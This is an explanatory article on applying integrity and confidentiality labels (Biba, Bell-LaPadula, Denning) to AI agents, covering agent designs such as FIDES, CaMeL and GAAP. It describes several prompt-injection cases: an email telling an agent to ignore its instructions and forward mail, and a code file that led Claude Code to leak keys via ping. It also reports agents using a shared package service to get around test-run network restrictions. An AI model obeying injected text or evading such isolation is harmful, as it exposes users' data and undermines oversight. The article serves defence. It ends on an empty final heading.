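# Integrity and confidentiality labels for AI agents: from blocking prompt injection to limiting what a model may learn

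## What labels on an agent's data are for

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or an email client and reading the results. Information-flow control is a computer security technique that attaches labels to data, carries them along as a program copies and combines the data, and checks them before the program takes a consequential action. In the mid-2020s, researchers and software firms began applying the technique to agents, mostly to stop attackers from hijacking an agent through the text it reads. The same labels could also help keep certain knowledge from the model itself. Whether a system built for one purpose can serve the other depends on what its labels record and when it checks them.

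### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Other agents follow the same pattern. The user sets a task. The agent program combines the task with standing instructions and a list of available tools in a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final reply.

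A model's context is the text it receives in one call, including earlier tool outputs. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a document the agent fetches at the second step is still in the context at the twentieth. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation, which may include condensed versions of what the model read earlier. The model can request a tool call but does not run the tool itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues stress in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that the application around the model decides whether to carry out the call. The application can therefore check the call without relying on the model's judgement.

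Prompt injection works because tool outputs and instructions arrive in the same stream of text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as placing instructions in external content so that the model does something the user did not ask for. In a typical case from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker wrote one of the emails, telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, the attacker has used the user's access to the mailbox.

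Filters that look for malicious text offer only partial protection. OpenAI reproduces an email, reported by outside security researchers in 2025, that reads like ordinary office correspondence about a restructuring. In testing, the attack worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, programs that classify inputs as malicious or harmless don't usually catch such messages, because doing so means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Labeling the email doesn't require detecting the lie, because the label depends only on the email having come from outside.

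### Labels, lattices and clearance

A label records the integrity and confidentiality of a piece of data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), integrity concerns "what sources influenced this data?" and confidentiality concerns "who may observe this data?" *SPA* (2026) traces the usual treatment of integrity to Biba and of confidentiality to Bell and LaPadula, whose formal models long predate AI agents.

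In the simplest case, each property takes two values. Data are untrusted (U) if an outsider could have shaped them and trusted (T) otherwise. They are restricted (H) if only some readers may see them and unrestricted (L) otherwise. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and Costa and colleagues use the same letters, but they use L to mean "public" and H to mean "secret". "Unrestricted" and "restricted" are better terms when the reader is a model, because a text can be public and still be unsuitable for that model to receive.

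The values come with an order, written ⊑, which can be read as "may flow to":

- T ⊑ U: trusted data may go wherever untrusted data are acceptable, but not the reverse.
- L ⊑ H: unrestricted data may go wherever restricted data are acceptable, but not the reverse.

"Untrusted" sits at the upper end of its scale, which takes some getting used to. A lattice is a set of labels ordered in this way, in which any two labels have a least label at or above both. This is called their join, written ⊔, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. Combining the two scales gives four labels, with (T, L) at the bottom and (U, H) at the top. Between them are (T, H) and (U, L), neither of which is above the other, and their join is (U, H).

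Anything derived from two sources gets the join of their labels. Suppose an agent summarises a restricted memo by a trusted colleague together with an unrestricted web page by a stranger. The summary gets (U, H), because the stranger may have influenced it and it may reveal the memo. This rule is imprecise for language models, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context influenced a reply. The basic design of Costa and colleagues therefore labels each reply with the join of the labels on everything the model received. One untrusted page makes all later replies untrusted while it stays in the context.

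Real systems often need finer scales. Costa and colleagues also describe confidentiality labels that list the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both, so the join is the intersection of the two lists. Integrity labels can list the possible writers, but their join is the union, because anyone who could write to either document could have contributed to the result.

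A reader's clearance is the highest confidentiality label of the data it may receive. A reader with clearance c may receive data with confidentiality label ℓ only when ℓ ⊑ c. On the two-value scale, a reader with clearance L may receive only unrestricted data, while a reader with clearance H may receive everything. The reader can be an employee, the members of a chat group, or a language model.

### Three different aims

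Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the routine in three steps: label the data, propagate the labels to whatever the agent derives from it, and check the labels before each tool call. The check allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a human. People use or propose this routine for three aims that they often conflate: defending against prompt injection, preventing leaks and limiting what a model may learn.

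Injection defence means stopping outside text from steering the agent. Costa and colleagues allow a consequential tool call, meaning one whose effects matter, only if the call and all its arguments carry the integrity label T. In the mailbox example, the attacker's email makes the context untrusted, so the request to forward a message fails the check even if the model was fooled.

Leak prevention means stopping the agent from passing secrets to people who should not have them. The rule is that a tool call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. This rule matters even when there is no attacker. Microsoft describes an agent that answers email for a user named Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet authorised to see the figures, has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both emails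 has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. An integrity rule that checked only whether an attacker had shaped the text would not block this reply.

Many attacks threaten both aims at once, which helps explain why people merge them. In one that Microsoft describes, a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private material and posts it as a public comment. A rule against leaks would block the last step. But as Costa and colleagues point out, that rule alone does not prevent injection. It only limits the damage, since the attacker can still steer the agent into any action that reveals nothing forbidden, such as deleting files.

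A limit on knowledge aims to stop the model from learning certain things at all, where "learning" means that the text enters the model's context. (The model's parameters do not change while an agent works.) Neither of the rules above does this, because both let the agent read any secret within its reach and only restrict what it may do afterwards. Costa and colleagues define the permitted readers as human users and treat a query to the model as having no consequences of its own. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) builds this assumption into a lattice of three classes. The highest is for a person's sensitive records, the middle one is for the agent's working memory once it has read such a record, and the lowest is for every destination other than that person and the agent. The lattice therefore lets the agent read the records and only stops them from flowing to outside destinations.

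A limit on what a model may learn is broken as soon as restricted tool output enters its context, and refusing to send an email later does not undo this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) comes closer to enforcing such a limit. It treats the model as an untrusted component and requires the surrounding system to keep secret data out of its responses unless the untrusted side is authorised to see it.

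### Reasons to keep knowledge from a model

The most ambitious reason for labelling data concerns systems confined to one technical domain. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant worry about what a very capable AI could do with knowledge about people. Suppose such a system designs a city's mass transit network, and human experts then judge the design. If the system knows a great deal about human judgement, the experts have trouble telling whether the design is good or only looks good. A design that looks good is better evidence of a good design when the system knows about transit but little about its judges. They add that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to deceive or manipulate them.

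The paper acknowledges several difficulties. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who set it, and it is unclear how to put a system to good use if it has no model of what its users want. Supervision also has a drawback, because a system that adapts to human oversight of its reasoning will tend to learn about its overseers. The argument covers what a system learns in training, whereas a label on a tool output controls only what reaches the model while it works. A model trained on ordinary web text will already know a good deal about people and their institutions. Labels cannot remove that knowledge, though they can keep the model from learning the details of a particular firm or procedure.

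A more everyday reason to limit what an agent may learn is that a task may not need the personal or otherwise sensitive data within the agent's reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the security principle of least privilege to agents, giving each component only the permissions its task requires. In one attack the paper analyses, instructions hidden in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read sensitive information such as access keys from a configuration file. The agent then sent the data to an attacker's server through the network command "ping", which Claude Code's developers had mistakenly exempted from human approval. An agent that had never received the keys could not have sent them, whatever gaps the approval rules had. Limiting what the agent knows helps prevent leaks here, but it is a stricter requirement than leak prevention because it also rules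 out reading that leads to no leak.

The best-measured reason for labelling an agent's data comes from tests, whose scores are of little use if the examiner cannot tell whether the agent reasoned out an answer or looked it up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web while answering questions from six public medical benchmarks. In one older benchmark, MedMCQA, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The main agent they tested, Tongyi Deep Research, scored 97.5% on MedMCQA questions whose answers it had found. It scored 84.4% on those where its searches had turned up sites associated with benchmarks but neither the question text nor the answer. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, which is not certain, and the effect on overall scores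 was modest, at most 4%.

Wang and colleagues recommend, among other measures, isolated sandboxes that keep answer keys out of an agent's reach. Isolation must also cover indirect routes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents in supposedly separate test runs used a shared software package service to communicate with one another and get around network restrictions.

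### A materials-research assistant

An invented example illustrates the differences. A manufacturing firm runs an assistant that helps its engineers choose alloys. The firm does not want the assistant to learn how institutions approve purchases, payments and licences, because it believes that without this knowledge the assistant would be less able to acquire resources it was not meant to have, if it ever tried. This extends Kumar and Garrabrant's concern from human psychology to office procedure, but the example does not depend on the extension being right. The model's clearance is L. During a task, its tools return four outputs.

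| Tool output | Integrity | Confidentiality | Could an outsider have planted instructions in it? | May this model receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated alloy table | Trusted (T) | Unrestricted (L) | No | Yes |
| Public web page on alloys | Untrusted (U) | Unrestricted (L) | Yes | Yes |
| The firm's own guide to purchase approval | Trusted (T) | Restricted (H) | No | No |
| Anonymous forum post on export licences | Untrusted (U) | Restricted (H) | Yes | No |

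The answers in the last two columns differ. A system designed only to block injection treats the web page as a risk but admits the purchase guide, because the firm wrote the guide and no outsider could tamper with it. A system that limits what the model may learn has to restrict the guide, but it can let the web page into the context as long as the agent is careful about what it does next.

The forum post is above this model's clearance even though anyone with a browser can read it. "Restricted" here means restricted for the model, whatever humans may read, so a post can be restricted even if an agent that forwarded it to a stranger would leak nothing confidential. The published answers to a medical exam have the same status for a model that is about to take the exam. Conversely, the alloy table might be a trade secret that the firm guards from competitors, but it is unrestricted for the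 model because the assistant needs it to do its job. A firm that wants both to prevent leaks and to limit what the model knows would have to record separately which humans may read a document and whether the model may.

Microsoft, working with GitHub, marks files from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted. That shortcut is sensible when the danger is a leak. But it would label the forum post unrestricted, and the firm's assistant would read it. The firm has to label by subject matter instead, and even that can miss things, because a page about titanium may mention in passing that its exporters need a licence.

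## What the formal models say about reading and writing

The rules that connect labels to reading and writing come from work on military computers in the 1970s, when users with different clearances began to share one machine. They concern subjects, which are running programs that act for users, and objects, which are anything that holds information, such as a file. In an agent, the main subject is the planner (the part that chooses which tools to call) together with its model. The objects include tool outputs and the mailboxes, order forms and notes that the planner changes through tool calls.

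### The two rule sets

In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) wanted to prevent what they called a compromise, in which a program gets information without the right clearance or without a need to know it. Their first report gives a rule only for reading and describes the gap this leaves. A program that may append to a file can add material more secret than the file's label, and someone with a low clearance can then read it. Later versions of the model close the gap with a rule for writing, known as the star-property.

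*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) addresses sabotage, which it treats as a change to a program or its data that nobody accounted for when they first checked that the program worked. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes, which many harmless programs read and logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database, but almost nobody should be able to change it. A confidentiality label can't express this, because a label low enough to let everyone read the database also lets everyone write to it.

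Let conf(x) be the confidentiality level of x and int(x) its integrity level. For confidentiality, ≤ means "no more secret than", and for integrity it means "no more trustworthy than". The rules for a subject s and an object o are:

| Model | s may read o only if | s may write o only if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | conf(o) ≤ conf(s) | conf(s) ≤ conf(o) |
| Biba's strict policy | int(s) ≤ int(o) | int(o) ≤ int(s) |

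Under Bell-LaPadula, a program reads at or below its own level and writes at or above it. Biba's strict policy reverses these rules, so a program reads at or above its own level and writes at or below it. Biba described several policies, but this is the one he recommended and the one people usually mean by "the Biba model". Both models put the value that needs more protection at the top, so U ≤ T. The flow order introduced earlier has T ⊑ U, and this difference explains the apparent conflict between the models.

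Each model needs two rules because harm can come directly or through an intermediary. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example for secrets. Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick opens the file in a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies it to a place where Harry can read it. The read rule stops Harry from opening the original, but the write rule is needed to stop the editor from making a copy that Harry can open.

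The two rules play opposite roles in preventing sabotage and in protecting secrets. Biba compares a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison hidden in food. His write rule blocks direct attacks by stopping a stranger's program from altering trusted data. His read rule blocks indirect attacks by stopping a trusted program from taking in something that a stranger prepared. Prompt injection is an indirect attack of this kind.

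The write rule in Bell-LaPadula restricts programs, not people. As Sandhu explains, a user cleared for secrets may write an unclassified document because the system trusts the user to leave the secrets out. It does not trust the user's programs, which might contain hidden instructions. An agent's planner should be treated like those programs, since any text in its context might steer it.

### The read rules applied to four tool outputs

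Suppose the planner in the materials firm's assistant has the integrity label T, because the firm wants to act on its decisions, and the clearance L. The two read rules then give these verdicts on its four tool outputs:

| Tool output | Label | Biba's read rule | Bell-LaPadula read rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated alloy table | (T, L) | Read | Read |
| Public web page on alloys | (U, L) | Refuse | Read |
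| The firm's guide to purchase approval | (T, H) | Read | Refuse |
| Anonymous forum post on export licences | (U, H) | Refuse | Refuse |

Biba's rule blocks the planner from reading the web page because the page is less trustworthy than the planner. The Bell-LaPadula rule blocks it from reading the purchase guide because the guide's label is above the planner's clearance. If Biba's rule were used to limit what the planner may know, it would wrongly block the web page and wrongly allow the purchase guide.

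Enforcing both rules leaves only the alloy table, which is little use to an assistant that has to search the web. Biba conceded that his strict policy puts many objects out of a program's reach, and offered a looser one, the ring policy. It keeps the write rule and drops the read rule, so a program may read anything but may change only objects at or below its own fixed level. The program must then check that what it reads has not corrupted it, and Biba expected someone to verify that it did this properly. Nobody can yet verify that a language model will ignore every instruction an attacker might plant, so the ring policy gives an agent little protection against prompt injection.

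### What the planner may write

For an agent, writing means any tool call that changes something, such as sending an email, placing an order or saving a note. A planner labelled (T, L) may write anywhere. Biba's write rule lets it change both trusted and untrusted objects, and the Bell-LaPadula write rule lets it add to both unrestricted and restricted ones. Restrictions appear only if the system lets the planner read something with a different label and then changes the planner's own label to match:

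| What the planner has read | Its label afterwards | Objects it may then write to |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy table only | (T, L) | All |
| The web page | (U, L) | (U, L) and (U, H) |
| The purchase guide | (T, H) | (T, H) and (U, H) |
| The forum post, or both the web page and the guide | (U, H) | (U, H) only |

An order form that the firm acts on without further checks has integrity T, so a planner that has read the web page may not fill it in, which protects against prompt injection.

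For confidentiality, a model with clearance L might later read an object labelled L, such as a shared notes file. The write rule forbids a planner that has read the purchase guide from using those notes to pass the guide's contents to other models, or to itself in a later session.

If the alloy assistant never receives restricted data, the Bell-LaPadula write rule constrains only the other components that do. Suppose the firm also runs a purchasing assistant with clearance H. That assistant may read the guide, but it must not write what it learns into notes that the alloy assistant can open. Keeping knowledge from one model therefore means checking the writes of every component that has the knowledge.

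The rules also let a planner with the label (T, L) overwrite the purchase guide, even though it may not read the guide. Sandhu notes that uncleared programs can damage secret files this way, and that some systems therefore let a program write only at its own level.

### One order for both properties

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) treats reading and writing as two cases of information flow. Her model has a finite set of labels, a flow order and a join, all introduced earlier.

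She argues that these parts must form a lattice for the rules to be consistent. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, a program can carry them from A to C in two steps, so forbidding the direct step would achieve nothing. Systems sometimes require an intermediate step, such as a program that removes secrets before release, but only as an exception. Similarly, if data labelled A and data labelled B may each flow to C, a program can move both to C and combine them. The rules must therefore let the combination flow to C, so the join must be the least label above both.

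Access control then needs only one relation. A subject with label p may read an object with label a only if a ⊑ p, and may write to an object with label b only if p ⊑ b. Anything that passes from the first object to the second through this subject satisfies

a ⊑ p ⊑ b.

This holds whatever the subject does with the data between reading and writing, so nobody has to analyse its reasoning, which is convenient when the subject is a language model.

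Biba's read rule, int(s) ≤ int(o), requires the object to be at least as trustworthy as the subject. In the flow order, where trusted data may flow to untrusted (T ⊑ U), this means that the object's label may flow to the subject's. His write rule converts in the same way, and Bell-LaPadula's rules already have this form. The two models seem opposed only because both put the more protected value at the top of the scale. Sandhu observes that nothing intrinsic requires this, and Biba inverted the integrity scale himself near the end of his report so that one verification method could serve both policies.

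With both scales running the same way, every label is a pair, and

(i₁, c₁) ⊑ (i₂, c₂) exactly when i₁ ⊑ i₂ and c₁ ⊑ c₂.

Mathematicians call this the product of the two lattices. It is useful because the code that computes the join of T and U as an agent combines its sources can also compute the join of L and H, so one engine can propagate both labels. The verdicts on the four outputs stay the same, because reversing a scale changes only the notation. The pairs also show when a subject can neither read nor write an object. A planner labelled (U, L) can't read the purchase guide because the guide is restricted, and can't write to it because the guide is trusted.

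Integrity and confidentiality need separate labels, even if one engine checks both. Suppose a firm gave everything a level lev(x) on a single "sensitivity" scale and applied both models to it. For a subject s to read an object o, Bell-LaPadula would require lev(o) ≤ lev(s) and Biba would require lev(s) ≤ lev(o). Both hold only if the levels are equal, and the same goes for writing, so, as Sandhu points out, no information could flow between levels. The scale also could not represent all of the firm's data. If its upper end means trusted and restricted, like the purchase guide, and its lower end means untrusted and unrestricted, like the web page, it has no place for the alloy table or the forum post.

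Biba thought it impractical to vet a person separately for confidentiality and integrity, since someone trusted not to reveal information is unlikely to sabotage it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model. The materials firm may trust its assistant's decisions about alloys completely and still want it to know nothing about purchasing.

### Fixed limits and floating labels

The strict rules assume that a subject's label stays fixed. Biba's low-water mark policy lets it float. The policy never refuses a read, but each time a subject reads an object, its integrity drops to the lower of the two levels:

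new int(s) = min(int(s), int(o)).

This is the join of the two labels in the flow order. The write rule then applies to the new level. The basic design of Costa and colleagues follows the same principle, labeling a model's reply with the join of the labels on everything in its context.

Biba proved that, under both the strict policy and the low-water mark policy, information can pass from one object to another through a chain of reads and writes only if the last object's integrity is no higher than the first's. The strict policy prevents the assistant from opening the web page, while the low-water mark policy lets it open the page but then prevents it from filling in the order form.

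Biba nevertheless disliked how the low-water mark behaved in practice. A program could shut itself out of files it needed just by reading something, and the only remedy was to restart it. Timing also matters, since an assistant can place its order before reading the web page but not after. These drawbacks are somewhat less serious for agents, because restarting means beginning a new context without the untrusted page, which is often easy, and the strict alternative would rule out web search altogether.

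The idea is older for confidentiality. *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* (Weissman, 1969) describes a high-water mark, meaning that a job's label rose to cover every file it had opened. Denning found a flaw in the published description. A job with top secret clearance could write to an existing file with a lower label regardless of what it had read, so it could copy top secret data into an unclassified file. Biba's version of the policy forbids such writes.

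Even with that repair, a high-water mark does not limit what a reader knows. Lowering a planner's integrity works because a planted instruction does no harm until the planner acts on it, so a check between reading and acting can still prevent the harm. But the alloy assistant learns how the firm approves purchases as soon as it opens the purchase guide. The assistant's label rises from L to H, and the write rule only keeps it from passing the contents to models with clearance L.

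Denning similarly writes that most users need a fixed clearance, because otherwise an unclassified user could raise his own clearance by opening top secret data. Bell and LaPadula's second theorem does not rule this out. It shows that a system stays secure even if it raises clearances while running, provided that each new access respects the clearances in force at the time. A system that raised every clearance to the highest level would meet that condition and would let everyone read everything. The theorem therefore protects a limit on access only if something outside the system sets that limit and keeps it fixed.

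A model can have different clearances for different uses. In Sandhu's account, a user cleared for top secret can log in at the secret level, and the programs run in that session have only secret access. A firm could likewise run the same model with clearance L for alloys and clearance H for purchasing. The model's parameters do not change between sessions, so information passes from one session to the other only if some component stores and transfers it.

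For the same reason, deleting the purchase guide from the context ends the model's access to the text but does not remove what the model wrote while the guide was there. A plan, a summary or a choice of supplier may still carry the same knowledge.

An agent that needs both protections can let one half of its label float and keep the other fixed. Let c be the planner's clearance, i its current integrity label and d a new tool output:

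1. Admit d only if conf(d) ⊑ c.
2. If d is admitted, replace i with i ⊔ int(d).
3. Allow a consequential tool call only if i = T.

Under this policy, the assistant reads the alloy table and keeps its integrity. It may also read the web page, but after that it needs approval to act. It never receives the purchase guide or the forum post.

Labels on documents can change too. Under Bell and LaPadula's second theorem, a system may lower a document's classification while running but may not raise it, because some reader may already hold the document. In an agent, that reader may be the planner. If the firm marks a web page as restricted after the planner has read it, the page stays in the context and the agent sends it to the model again with every call. Checking only new tool outputs would miss the page, so the agent has to recheck the whole context whenever labels change.

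### Categories

Secrecy levels are ranked, and clearance for one level includes every level below it, so levels alone can't limit access by subject. Suppose the firm's purchasing assistant must read approval procedures but should not learn alloy formulas, while the alloy assistant needs the formulas but should not learn the procedures. Whichever subject is given the higher level, the assistant cleared for that level can read both.

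A category is a subject-matter mark that a reader must also hold in order to read the data. Bell and LaPadula's first report already includes them, under the name "needs-to-know". A subject may read an object only if two conditions hold:

- The subject's clearance level is at least as high as the object's classification.
- The subject's set of categories contains every category on the object.

With the categories "formulas" and "procedures", each assistant can hold the category it needs. Neither assistant's set of categories contains the other's, so neither can read the other's documents. The labels L and H are equivalent to a system with a single category, which restricted documents carry and unrestricted ones do not.

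Sets of categories form a lattice in which the join is the union, so a report that draws on both subjects carries both marks, and neither assistant may read it. The alloy assistant also can't read the web page about titanium that mentions an export licence in passing, because that one sentence restricts the whole page. Biba notes that a mechanism that controls access only to whole files can't enforce a policy about parts of files. The firm would have to label passages instead of pages, or lose useful material.

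A set of n categories can form 2ⁿ combinations, though organisations use few of them. Sandhu cites a lattice based on US military practice, with four levels and eight categories. It allows 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use.

Missing categories are a bigger problem when labels are meant to limit what a model may learn. A document with no categories is at the bottom of the lattice, so any reader with a high enough level may read it. If nobody notices that a page describes licensing, the alloy assistant will receive it. A firm can prevent this by assigning every category to unreviewed documents, but the assistant would then see little of the web. Integrity labels are easier to assign because they depend only on a document's origin.

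### Noninterference

The rules so far govern which objects a subject may open. Noninterference is a broader requirement: changing the restricted data must make no difference to anything that a reader without clearance for them can see. For a model with clearance L, let u be all the unrestricted data available during a task, r the restricted data, and C(u, r) everything that enters the model's context. Noninterference requires

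C(u, r) = C(u, r′) for every u and for all r and r′.

Because models and some tools behave randomly, this must mean that the two sides have the same probability distribution. In the example, the assistant's context must look the same whether the purchase guide asks for one signature or three. If the firm also wants to hide the guide's existence, the context must also look the same when there is no guide.

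This requires an agent to do more than block restricted text. Suppose a search tool finds the ten best matches, removes one that is restricted and returns the other nine. The missing result reveals that a restricted document matched the query, and a few well-chosen queries could reveal what the document is about. To prevent this, the tool would have to exclude restricted documents before ranking. A message such as "access to the purchase approval guide denied" reveals even more. Denning warned of a similar trick, in which a program deliberately triggers security violations so that its owner can work out a secret from the log of aborted operations.

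Information can also pass through a choice of action, even when no restricted data is copied. Denning calls this implicit flow. Her example is the instruction "if a = 0 then set b to 0", where b is not 0 at the start. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the instruction never changed b. In the materials firm, the purchasing assistant might read the guide and then decide whether to send the alloy assistant a job. If the job arrives, the alloy assistant learns something about the guide, even if the message contains none of its text.

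Floating labels on data can miss such flows. Denning reproduces a short program by Fenton, another security researcher. In it, a is a restricted true-or-false value, and b and c start as false and unrestricted. The program sets c to true if a is false, then sets b to true if c is false.

- If a is true, the program leaves c alone. It then finds that c is false and sets b to true.
- If a is false, the program sets c to true and marks c as restricted. It then leaves b alone, so b stays false.

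In both cases, b ends up equal to a but is still labeled "unrestricted". The system updates a label only when it writes a value, but here the program also conveys information by not writing one.

A fixed label on a whole component avoids the problem. A component that can read only at or below its label and write only at or above it cannot send information downward, whatever it does or doesn't do. But the rule applies to tools as well as to the planner. A search tool with access to both restricted and unrestricted documents has to carry the label H, and so do its results, which the alloy assistant then can't read. The firm must either build a separate index of only unrestricted documents or make an exception and trust the tool to filter correctly.

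Even under these rules, a program can reveal information through its use of memory or processing time, which other programs on the same machine can detect. Denning excludes these covert channels from her model, and Sandhu treats them as an engineering problem, though he reports that they can carry several million bits a second if nobody tries to limit them. An agent might notice them through timeouts or the timestamps on tool outputs.

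A system can also satisfy noninterference while its model learns what the firm wanted to hide. The requirement covers only data labelled as restricted, and the join of L and L is L. If a hundred unrestricted invoices show who signed for which amounts, the assistant can infer the approval procedure without reading the guide. Categories help only if the firm sees the danger in advance. Denning notes that a database with separate categories for names and salaries can control the pairing of a name with a salary separately from either list. The firm could likewise put the signatures and amounts on its invoices in separate categories.

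The flow through the user may be the hardest to stop. An engineer who has read the purchase guide might tell the assistant to get a particular manager's signature before ordering. Strict noninterference would require the label H on anything that engineer writes, so the assistant could take no instructions from its own user. The firm will probably trust the engineer to leave such details out, as Sandhu describes for human users.

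## What published agent designs imply about where to check

A clearance has no effect until some part of the agent program compares it with a label. Most published designs put their checks just before tool calls, because that is where an injected instruction or a leak does harm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes designs that limit which data a component receives from designs that track the data afterwards. To limit what a model may learn, the program has to use the tracking designs' labels to decide what the model receives, so it must check them before passing data to the model.

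### The planning loop in FIDES

FIDES, the full agent design of Costa and colleagues, is a good place to start because it already carries both integrity and confidentiality labels. It splits the agent program into a planner, which keeps the conversation history and picks the next action, and a loop, which carries the action out. The loop handles three kinds of action:

1. **Query the model.** The loop sends the model the history and the tool descriptions. It labels the response with the join of their labels, ℓ_history ⊔ ℓ_tools.
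2. **Call a tool.** The loop tests the call against a policy and stops if the call fails. Otherwise it runs the tool and labels the result ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ_arguments ⊔ ℓ_read, where ℓ_read is the join of the labels on all stored data the tool may read. Any stored data the tool may change get the same label.
3. **Finish.** The loop returns the reply to the user.

The policy for tool calls consists of the two rules described earlier, one against injection and one against leaks.

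With these rules alone, an agent that reads one stranger's email can no longer take any consequential action. FIDES avoids this with a function called HIDE. Let ℓ be the label on a piece of tool output and ℓ_σ the current label of the context. If ℓ ⋢ ℓ_σ, the program stores the piece in a variable outside the context and shows the model only the variable's name. HIDE checks each field of structured output separately, so the model may see an email's trusted timestamp next to a placeholder for its subject line. The context keeps its old label because the stored piece never enters it.

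The planner can still use text it can't see. If a user asks it to forward three emails to a colleague, it calls the messaging tool with a placeholder such as #read_emails_0 as the message, and the program replaces the placeholder with the text just before the tool runs. An attacker may have written the text, but had no influence on the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

FIDES provides two tools for tasks that depend on what a variable contains. `inspect` copies the content into the context and raises the context's label accordingly. `query_llm` passes the content to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answer in a new variable. For example, the planner can use `query_llm` to check whether an email requests a meeting, inspect only the yes-or-no answer, and then use `query_llm` again to extract the date and participants into another variable for the calendar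 tool.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

The quarantined model comes from the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes the pattern as pairing a privileged model, which has tools but never sees untrusted data, with a quarantined model, which sees the data but has no tools. The two models exchange only variable names.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this pattern. According to *SPA*, CaMeL's privileged model translates the user's request into a program before any tool has run. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and CaMeL checks these records against a policy for each tool. The privileged model never sees the values. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* identifies this as the main difference from FIDES, whose planner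 may look inside a variable if it accepts the restrictions that follow. (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe both as designs that first write code to solve the task, but FIDES chooses its tool calls one at a time.)

CaMeL's privileged model sees no tool output, so it learns very little during a task, however the data is labelled. At the materials firm, it would see neither the purchase guide nor the public web page on alloys, while the quarantined model could read both. The firm wants the privileged model to see more than this, and it may want to restrict what the quarantined model can read.

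### Checking what goes to the model

FIDES can already label the purchase guide correctly, as (T, H). The planner can still read the guide, because Costa and colleagues treat a query to the model as inconsequential and the loop checks nothing when it sends one. Their threat model justifies this by assuming that the model is trustworthy and that attackers can't observe what the program sends it. Under those assumptions, giving the model a secret is not a leak.

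HIDE compares both halves of the label, so it would put the guide in a variable, since (T, H) ⋢ (T, L). But the planner can then call `inspect`, which copies the guide into the context and changes the context's label to (T, H). The integrity half is still T, so the assistant can still place orders using what it has learned. The version that Costa and colleagues tested protects the guide even less. It created variables only when the integrity label required it and left confidentiality to the checks on tool calls, so the guide would have gone straight into the context.

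HIDE also compares each output's label with the context's current label, which rises as more restricted data enters. Once the context has reached H, further restricted documents satisfy H ⊑ H and enter the context directly instead of being stored in variables. This makes sense for a mechanism meant to keep the context's label low so that the agent can go on acting, but limiting what the model may learn requires comparing each output's label with a fixed clearance.

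The paper itself says where the missing check could go. If model queries are not inconsequential, the loop can apply its policy as soon as the planner proposes any action, including a query. For a model m with clearance c_m, the loop would send a query only if

conf(ℓ_history ⊔ ℓ_tools) ⊑ c_m.

This check alone would bring the agent to a halt, because one restricted document in the history would block every later query. Two other parts of FIDES have to change with it:

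- HIDE puts an output in a variable if conf(ℓ) ⋢ c_m, whatever the current label of the context, and otherwise decides on integrity as before.
- `inspect` refuses to open a variable if conf(ℓ) ⋢ c_m.

The alloy assistant could then still open the web page, labelled (U, L), but would lose its right to place orders by doing so. It could not open the guide. If the firm also wants to prevent leaks, it keeps the list of human readers as a separate label that floats as before.

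*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a design. Its system, GAAP, treats the company that runs the model as an outside party, so showing data to the model counts as a disclosure. The model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, and an interpreter on the user's side looks up the values. To check a user in for a flight, the interpreter can pass the date of birth to the airline without showing it to the model. Before the plan shows a result to the model, or to a quarantined model, GAAP checks whether the user has permitted it.

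A permission in GAAP is a yes or no for one data item and one outside party, so the firm could enter "no" for the purchase guide and the model's provider. Unlike a clearance system, GAAP asks the user to decide when it finds no entry, and by default it remembers the answer for later tasks. An engineer in a hurry could therefore give the assistant permanent access to the guide with one click. The firm would have to reserve that decision for someone who doesn't need the answer to continue working. GAAP also protects only confidentiality, so an injected instruction can still change what the agent does as long as no data go to the wrong party. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining it with a system that protects integrity.

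### Eight places to check

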